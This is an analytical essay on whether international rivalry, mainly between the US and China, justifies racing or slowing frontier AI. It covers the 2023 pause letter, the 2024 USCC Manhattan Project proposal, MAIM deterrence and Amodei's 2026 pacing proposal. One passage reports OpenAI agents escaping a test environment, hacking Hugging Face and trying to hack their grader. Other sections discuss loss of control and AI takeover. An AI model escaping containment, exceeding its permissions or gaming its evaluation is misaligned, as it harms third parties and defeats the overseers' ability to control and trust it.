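# Whether international competition justifies restraint or sustained investment in frontier AI

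## The argument from rivalry and what it assumes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do that work, most of them in the United States and China. Since 2023 many researchers have asked for it to slow down, and more recently some of the companies' leaders have too. They fear that developers will lose control of systems they poorly understand, or that hostile users will turn those systems into weapons. Governments and companies often answer that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would gain from the delay. Officials use this argument from rivalry both to oppose regulation and to support spending.

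President Donald Trump made the argument briefly in September 2026, when he said that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower pace the day before. In May, Trump had called off an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony because he worried that it could weaken the American lead (Fortune, 2026). But the argument has not blocked every measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in June that Trump had signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of new models.

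The leading American laboratories, run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three of the main Chinese developers, publish many of their models for anyone to download. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes a White House opposed to slowing down, a divided and inactive Congress, and a Chinese leadership that pursues its own approach to governing AI. A country without a frontier laboratory has no frontier development of its own to slow or speed up, so it has to decide instead whose models to depend on and how to use them.

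### How developers build and copy models

To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through it while a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs improve. Frontier training does this at the largest scale and with the newest methods. It requires a great deal of compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Governments can block the sale of chips abroad far more easily than the spread of ideas. This is why export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to other countries, are such a large part of the contest between the United States and China.

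Anyone who has a model's weights can run or modify it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights and cannot take them back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer that has fallen behind can also catch up by distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Ordinary paid access to the better model may be enough.

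If AI systems came to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, the contest would change altogether. Part of this has already happened. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, though coding is only one part of research. Many people in the field expect the process to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human performance in nearly every field.

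### The pause letter of 2023

An early instance of the argument from rivalry came in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It stated explicitly that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

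A companion text, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), explained that products already on the market could stay there. It suggested pausing only training runs above some amount of computation, as a proxy for how powerful a model is. This proxy weakens as algorithms improve, because better methods get the same result with less computation. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable.

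Pentagon officials opposed a pause. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," chief information officer John Sherman said on 3 May, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Craig Martell, the chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that the United States would lose its leadership if it paused for six months. Three weeks later Sherman rejected a pause again, this time also on behalf of the intelligence community.

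Sherman's remark is a good objection to an American pause, but the letter had asked everyone to pause, so he needed to show that a global pause was unachievable. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reports that he called a global halt virtually impossible. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had told senators in April that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to broker, as Defense Daily reported. The argument therefore depended mainly on the difficulty of verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Martell and the institute contradicted each other on how much harm a six-month pause would do, and neither estimated how far behind China was.

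### The five premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The rival is trying to reach the same goal.
2. The rival is close enough to get there first.
3. Leading brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. Slowing down at home does not slow the rival.
5. Losing the lead would do more harm than moving too fast.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds the case for racing from slightly different assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it confers a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or probably will. The paper then presents the case as a game between two countries. The table gives the payoffs to country A, first as advocates of racing see them and then after each of the paper's two corrections. Only the order of the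 numbers matters.

| | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dangers of haste counted | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Lasting advantage also doubted | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

On the advocates' view, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Counting the dangers of haste makes the outcome worse without changing either side's choice, because 1 is still better than 0. Doubt about the lasting advantage removes the gain from racing alone, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in the bottom row racing is never worse than holding back and is better if B races, so a cautious government using those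 numbers would still race.

Their case depends on a claim missing from the table, that A's restraint makes B's restraint more likely. They also allow that human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. If so, and if a second racer adds much to the danger, A's payoff could be lower when both race than when only B does, and the advice would reverse. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless.

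The premises can fail one at a time, and different things follow when they do.

On the rival's goal, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public words or conduct to suggest a dash for superintelligence. Public conduct is weak evidence about a secret programme. Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as his company's primary objective, but one company's ambition does not establish a national project. If premise 1 is false, American racing could make it true, since China may feel compelled to join. The 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI depends most directly on this premise, because the programme is designed to race a rival.

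Premise 2 depends on measurements of the capability gap, which is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months. A wider gap lets the leader delay longer without losing its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of racing, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government bent on dominance would ever use its lead that way. Whether the United States has a lead to use depends on estimates of how far a slower pace would set it back, and on what can be inferred about the gap from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

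The lasting advantage in premise 3 usually rests on recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect it. Once AI systems do most AI research, the side with the better systems also improves faster, so even a small gap keeps widening, and the leader can use its advantage to build weapons that neutralise everyone else's defences. Other experts expect AI to replace a great deal of human labour without upsetting the balance of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a middle position. They argue that very advanced AI might well dominate today's AI but still fail to dominate a competitor one step behind. To dominate, the leader might need to be at, say, level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Theft, distillation and sabotage all make a lead of that size harder to gain or keep.

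Premises 2 and 3 are in tension. If followers can copy quickly, the rival is close but no lead lasts, and if leads do last, a rival that is behind today should have trouble overtaking. The argument requires that a rival can catch up now but a loser cannot catch up later, which makes sense only if there is a threshold after which catching up is no longer possible. Recursive self-improvement could be that threshold. Without it, the prize is smaller, such as a temporary military edge or a larger share of the market. The American military's reliance on commercial models and the effort to keep Chinese models out of the American market show what those are worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model in which a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, as does moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible.

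Sherman relied on the fourth premise. It can fail through diplomacy, if the rival agrees to slow down and accepts checks, and the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing are the obvious test. It can also fail without an agreement, because a country that sees its opponent holding back has less reason to fear domination and so less reason to hurry. A developer that advances partly by distilling American models also has less to copy when those models improve more slowly. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, which is one of the points in dispute over Kimi K3.

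The remaining question is whether pausing or racing would do more harm. Senator Mike Rounds called a pause the greater risk at a hearing in April 2023, TechTarget reported. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, liken this kind of thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. Racing also affects that risk by leaving less time for safety work. If it doubles the rate of progress, safety researchers get half as long with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Advocates of speed reply that safety research needs frontier models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This is a serious point about technical research, but it applies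 much less to laws and treaties, which take time however good the models are.

If premise 3 is true, it adds to both sides of this comparison, because a bigger prize for the winner makes losing worse and also gives the loser a stronger motive to attack before its rival wins. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is unlikely for now, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They expect the danger to grow if one side could see the other's systems rapidly improving themselves. The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development and the mathematical models of a race both depend on how these harms compare.

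### What "slowing down" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a pause with pacing. A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined kind of development for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing lets development continue but deliberately keeps it below the maximum speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that progress would still seem fast under pacing. The argument that "we cannot stop while China continues" is therefore an objection to a pause but not to pacing.

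Delaying a release is an even milder form of restraint, because the developer already has the model and can keep using it internally, even to help build the next one. The company may lose customers, but the delay need not reduce the country's lead in research.

Two further policies target the rival. A government can restrict the rival's products at home, for example by barring American agencies or companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This reduces Chinese developers' user base but doesn't restrict the work in their laboratories or remove copies already downloaded elsewhere. A government can also restrict the rival's inputs, as the United States did in October 2022 with export controls on AI chips and later on the equipment for making them. Matheny, in the same testimony in which he dismissed a verifiable pause, called such controls an appropriate first step because they could at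 least delay China's access to the best chips. Input controls are compatible with both racing, where they widen the lead, and pacing, where they offset some of the lost time. Washington has applied them inconsistently, and has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

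"Investment in AI" also covers two kinds of spending. Spending on frontier research pays for larger training runs and the people who design them, while spending on deployment puts existing models to work in offices, factories and armies. The Pentagon's position in 2023 did not distinguish between them. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, counted at least 685 AI projects under way at the department as of early 2021. Its examples are targeting and navigation for an army vehicle, logistics and maintenance. A halt to training models larger than GPT-4 would not have affected that work. Martell said that the vast majority of the demand for AI he heard could be met with "clean data and a dashboard".

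A government could therefore slow its frontier laboratories and speed up adoption in the same year. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks why the debate treats model capabilities as decisive and gives little attention to manufacturing, energy and deployment. If those matter as much as he suspects, a country could lose some months of progress at the frontier and still gain on its rival.

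## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI first

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) lists this first among the ten it considers most important of its 32 recommendations. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

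The programme would have worked largely through private companies. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before other orders, so a laboratory building a data centre could get its chips ahead of ordinary customers.

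The recommendation specifies no funding amount, deadline or safety conditions. Its definition of AGI is also inconsistent. The commissioners wrote that AGI is "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first criterion but not the second, so Congress could not have told from the text when the programme had succeeded.

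### The case for being first

The commissioners argued for racing only in general terms, saying that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. The detailed argument comes mostly from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published five months earlier. Amadori and colleagues quote it throughout their account of what they call the dominance doctrine.

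Aschenbrenner's argument for a crash programme depends on AGI arriving soon. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and a government that expected it in 2070 would have little reason to start such a programme.

The next step in the argument is that automating AI research makes a small lead larger. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when AI systems take over AI research, and research then goes ten times as fast. If China automated its own research six months later, it would still be six months behind, but that gap would equal five years of progress at the old rate. This is why Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

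The lead then has to become military power. Aschenbrenner's examples include superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and missile defence in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Missile defence matters most because nuclear weapons currently protect weaker powers from stronger ones. A country that could stop a retaliatory strike could force every other AI programme in the world to shut down, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage. The loser would have no chance to recover, so advocates of racing regard second place as intolerable even if the runner-up is only a few months behind.

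Many of them add that it matters who wins. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. The corresponding fear is of a dictatorship that no revolt or foreign army could ever remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the moral argument that a liberal democracy might be less likely to abuse such power, and might either leave other states alone or spread its own freedoms to them.

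Aschenbrenner also had a plan for ending the race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on proliferation. He thought China would agree only after it knew it could not win.

A government that gives the whole chain of reasoning for racing only a one-in-ten chance of being right may still want the programme, because losing the race would be permanent and the programme would cost only money. This assumes that haste adds no danger of its own. Anyone who takes a ten per cent chance of foreign domination this seriously has to take a ten per cent chance of losing control of the AI just as seriously.

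### Whether China is racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The Commission's report does not support this claim. It mentions AGI only where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. Its technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), presents evidence about something broader than AGI.

Some of that evidence comes from official plans. In July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, the State Council published a strategy to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and application by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to modernise traditional industries. Most of the remaining evidence concerns spending. The Commission cites an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a state-backed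 chip fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. Officials also aimed to raise the country's total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.

A country racing to AGI would do all this, but so would one that wanted a large AI industry and had just lost access to the best foreign chips. Most of the chip factories that China is adding make older types of chips for cars, appliances and similar products. We therefore can't tell from the spending whether China is racing to AGI.

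Other facts in the same chapter suggest that China was not leading a state effort to build AGI quickly. About fifty Chinese companies were developing models in June 2024, and Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained that having so many wasted computing power, which a Manhattan Project would have pooled. Chinese regulators also made developers prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that a model's answers were "safe", including politically. A government in a hurry would probably have dropped that requirement. People in the industry estimated that Chinese models were at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years.

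Later research mostly contradicts Helberg as well. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and finds the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems in 2025 and that researchers still moved between the leading countries. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for the AI+ initiative are consistent with this. Their main targets are for adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

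This evidence covers what Beijing has announced well, but it is much weaker on what Chinese companies may achieve. Alibaba has said openly that it is pursuing AGI, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The argument from rivalry does not depend on a government plan. American companies reached the frontier without one, and a Chinese company could do the same and then attract the state's interest. China also has a record of national crash programmes, including the one that produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. A secret programme is possible too, but the Commission quotes two analysts who thought Chinese firms mostly could not get chips on the scale of the largest American clusters, and a secret programme would have had to draw on the same short supply. On balance, Chinese companies are pursuing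 AGI, but nobody has shown that the Chinese state is racing to build it.

The United States has overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence judged in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, analysts used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four, while the United States had dozens. The American build-up still went ahead, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

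The parallel with AI is loose. The Commission never claimed that China was ahead, so any mistake it made was about China's aims, which satellites cannot photograph. Such estimates can also understate a rival's progress. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. The original Manhattan Project is a closer precedent. It began out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued after American investigators in Europe had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one. An AGI programme begun out of fear of China might likewise continue even if the threat turned out to be smaller than expected.

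### Whether the first AGI would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could get far enough ahead to dominate, partly because its models could be stolen. AI companies are generally at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. A spy service that copied a model's weights would eliminate much of the lead in a day.

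Theft equalises less than it seems to, however, because a country with stolen weights and few chips can run only a few copies of the model. If progress comes from running very many AI researchers in parallel, the country with more chips will pull ahead again, and the other will have to keep stealing to catch up. An advocate of racing could count the risk of theft as a reason for a Manhattan Project, since the Army would presumably guard the weights better than a start-up does.

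A second doubt is whether better AI quickly makes a stronger army. The paper cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so people would still have to build the factories, though Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve that problem too. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. An attacker would also have to destroy almost every warhead, because a first strike that destroyed 99 per cent of several hundred would still leave enough to destroy cities.

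The third doubt is whether anyone would stay in control of the leading AI, which a decisive advantage requires. Proponents of racing assume that research could speed up so much that a six-month lead becomes insurmountable. But research that fast would also leave the leader very little time to notice that its systems are pursuing the wrong goals, which makes it more likely that humans lose control of them.

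Supporters of racing can answer that AI will also speed up safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the capabilities of a developer's systems stay within the range it knows how to handle. Safety research widens that range, and testing shows when the systems are about to leave it, but a developer can use that warning only if it is able to stop. Aschenbrenner's plan provides for stopping, since he wanted to use part of the lead for safety, but the Commission's plan does not.

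The paper lists five routes to a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths, and perfect technical control of AGI would remove only one, takeover by a system with its own goals. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls the system, a preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines without any individual choosing it. Supporters of racing will reply that these dangers remain if China wins, and that the United States would then have less say over them. That is true unless American restraint also slows China, as the paper maintains.

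Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their doubts about the decisive advantage inconclusive and lower their estimate of the value of winning only "modestly". That seems right, since an intelligence explosion that stayed under control could still produce a dominant power, but the advocates need every step in their argument to be true, and several are weak.

### A common interest in not racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that both governments have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because each could lose, provoke a war, or help build something that escapes everyone's control. They also argue that preventive attack isn't the only risk of war. A race would put AI into military command sooner and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. And because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides could enter a confrontation believing that they were stronger. The most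 likely place for such a confrontation is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They also list the conditions for Aschenbrenner's deal to work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either give in to threats or be disarmed with acceptable losses. Washington would have to care about safety once it had won. The American government would also have to remain democratic while holding more power than any government in history, even though that power would be useful to a would-be dictator at home. This last condition is a problem for the claim that a democratic lead is safer, which relies on elections, courts and a free press to restrain the winner. A decisive advantage over every foreign army might also be decisive against domestic opponents.

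A shared interest does not by itself prevent a race. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer mutual restraint, and researchers use formal models of AI races to study when that preference is enough. Rendall and colleagues therefore emphasise a step a country can take alone, which is to give away its safety research. They cite the Cold War precedent of permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union because it did not want a Soviet accident either. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because these devices make a warhead safer without making it more powerful, whereas a method for getting AI to do what its operators want also makes the AI more useful to them, including for racing.

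### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a different objection, that rivals would not let a bid for dominance succeed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival heading for superintelligence would first sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither makes the attempt. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of breaking the project before it is finished.

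This objection is uncomfortable for advocates of racing because it follows from their own beliefs. If losing the race means permanent subjection, China has a strong reason to sabotage an American project that is about to succeed. China would also have a better idea of when to worry and where to strike if the programme were publicly announced and its chips were concentrated in a few enormous sites.

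It is less certain that the threat would work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think deterrence deserves further study, see two main weaknesses. Deterrence would be temporary, because better algorithms and ways of spreading training over many sites would eventually make the large data centres unnecessary. It could also become more dangerous as defences improve. A well-guarded project, with AI systems repairing its software, might withstand hackers and saboteurs, leaving missiles as the only credible threat, perhaps aimed at a building that one side wrongly believed to contain a secret training run. Even today, states at war have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks.

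The threat also works only if both sides believe in it. A government that considers superintelligence science fiction will not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. A visible intelligence explosion might change that government's mind, but by then there might be little time to act.

The weakness of MAIM would support the case for racing if Washington could be sure that Beijing could not or would not interfere. In the months before AGI, Washington would have to judge how well Beijing understood American progress, how frightened Beijing was, and whether Chinese hackers were already inside the system. A misjudgement could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

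### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest Washington has come to the Commission's programme. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump Administration, 2025), opens by declaring America "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the administration called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

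According to COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused 'Genesis Mission'*, an account from an association of social science societies, the order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform on the government's scientific datasets. Researchers are to use it to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. This could produce better materials, reactors or chips, and some of the work may also help AI research. But the goal is not to acquire AGI before China, and most of the work could continue if frontier laboratories slowed down.

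The label has since become grander. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) presented eighteen new projects as work on "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", bringing the first year's total to 297. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that the twelve second-phase awards among the eighteen came to $159 million. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, more than $30 billion in today's money. The awards are only part of the mission's total, because the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) also claims billions in partnerships with companies.

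By November 2026, Darío Gil, the director of the Genesis Mission, had spent months asking Congress for more funding, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). He was also disputing reports that his office had diverted money from other research to pay for the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), published the same week.

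## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier development

Less than two years after the Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading American laboratories, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins with his resignation.

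Aschenbrenner had also wanted to trade part of the American lead for safety, but only after the United States had built up that lead. Amodei thinks it is time to start trading.

### Why slow down now

Amodei's first reason is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. He fears this process could outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they are building.

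His second reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the company's AI agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports hundreds of agents and thousands of unauthorised actions. Amodei says nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance.

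The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same aims and more ability might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His case for slowing down depends on abilities improving faster than developers can correct bad behaviour, not on that date, which is a guess. He reports that similar though milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

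Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of studying this behavior before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

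This partially answers the objection that safety research needs frontier models and would therefore slow down along with them. If today's models already offer more to study than researchers can get through, a lack of newer models is not what limits the research. But the bacteria comparison could also be used against Amodei, because someone in 2029 might say the same about the models of 2026 and conclude that slowing down in 2026 had also been premature. His best reply is that the next generation may be able to do serious harm while researchers are studying it, which was not true of the models that followed GPT-4.

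### Evaluators, coordination and treaties

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In the first, each frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. The other steps depend on this one, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did.

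In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

The companies would also have to decide what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes some options. A standard could be based on what models can do, how much compute goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. None of these is easy to use. A compute limit like the one suggested in 2023 would weaken as algorithms improve. A capability limit requires tests that everyone trusts, and a developer may discover that a model exceeds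 the limit only after training it.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rivals to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategically by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

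He also says that any agreement must be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A speed limit is not narrow, and if AI advances speed up further AI research, a country that secretly ran at full speed while its rival held back would gain more with each month of cheating. This agreement therefore needs the strongest verification. In the Patriot Post commentary, Geoffrey Douglas points out that a warhead is only a weapon, whereas the same AI system can do both civilian and military work, so inspectors could not simply look for forbidden objects.

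### How much slowing the lead would pay for

Bauschard reports that, in Amodei's view, rivalry with China limits the plan, because democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

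If the American lead is nine months and China's speed does not change, American companies could take 21 months over work that would otherwise take 12, and China would draw level at the end. After that, they would have to keep up with China. A nine-month lead allows nine months of delay in total, rather than nine months in every year. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so he needs either a lead at least that long or for China to slow down. The research group Forethought has estimated how much of the lead a slower pace would use up.

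This explains why Amodei, in an essay about slowing down, also asks for tougher measures against China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wants Washington to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants better security around the newest models. He has long favoured export controls. When ChinaTalk interviewed him after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, it quoted his view that the releases had made these controls "even more existentially important".

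The measures that would make it safer for the United States to slow down also make China less likely to cooperate. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that the study looked at voters rather than leaders. Governments have signed arms treaties with enemies they described in worse terms. The content of the offer is probably a bigger obstacle than its tone. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently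 in second place, and that Washington should use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. On that view, export controls are useful in bargaining only if the United States is prepared to give some of them up.

### What the other companies endorsed

The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but they did not all endorse the same thing.

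Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He later said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and that competitive pressure on the United States did not justify recklessness. OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days before the essay. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes a post in which Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supports common international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Lehane also asks for mandatory national safety requirements and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

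Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, replied that he agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal, and the Patriot Post counts both men among those who followed Anthropic on evaluators. Neither man specified a numerical limit, such as a maximum length for training runs or a minimum interval between models. Three days after the essay appeared, Leicht had seen little substantive engagement with Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

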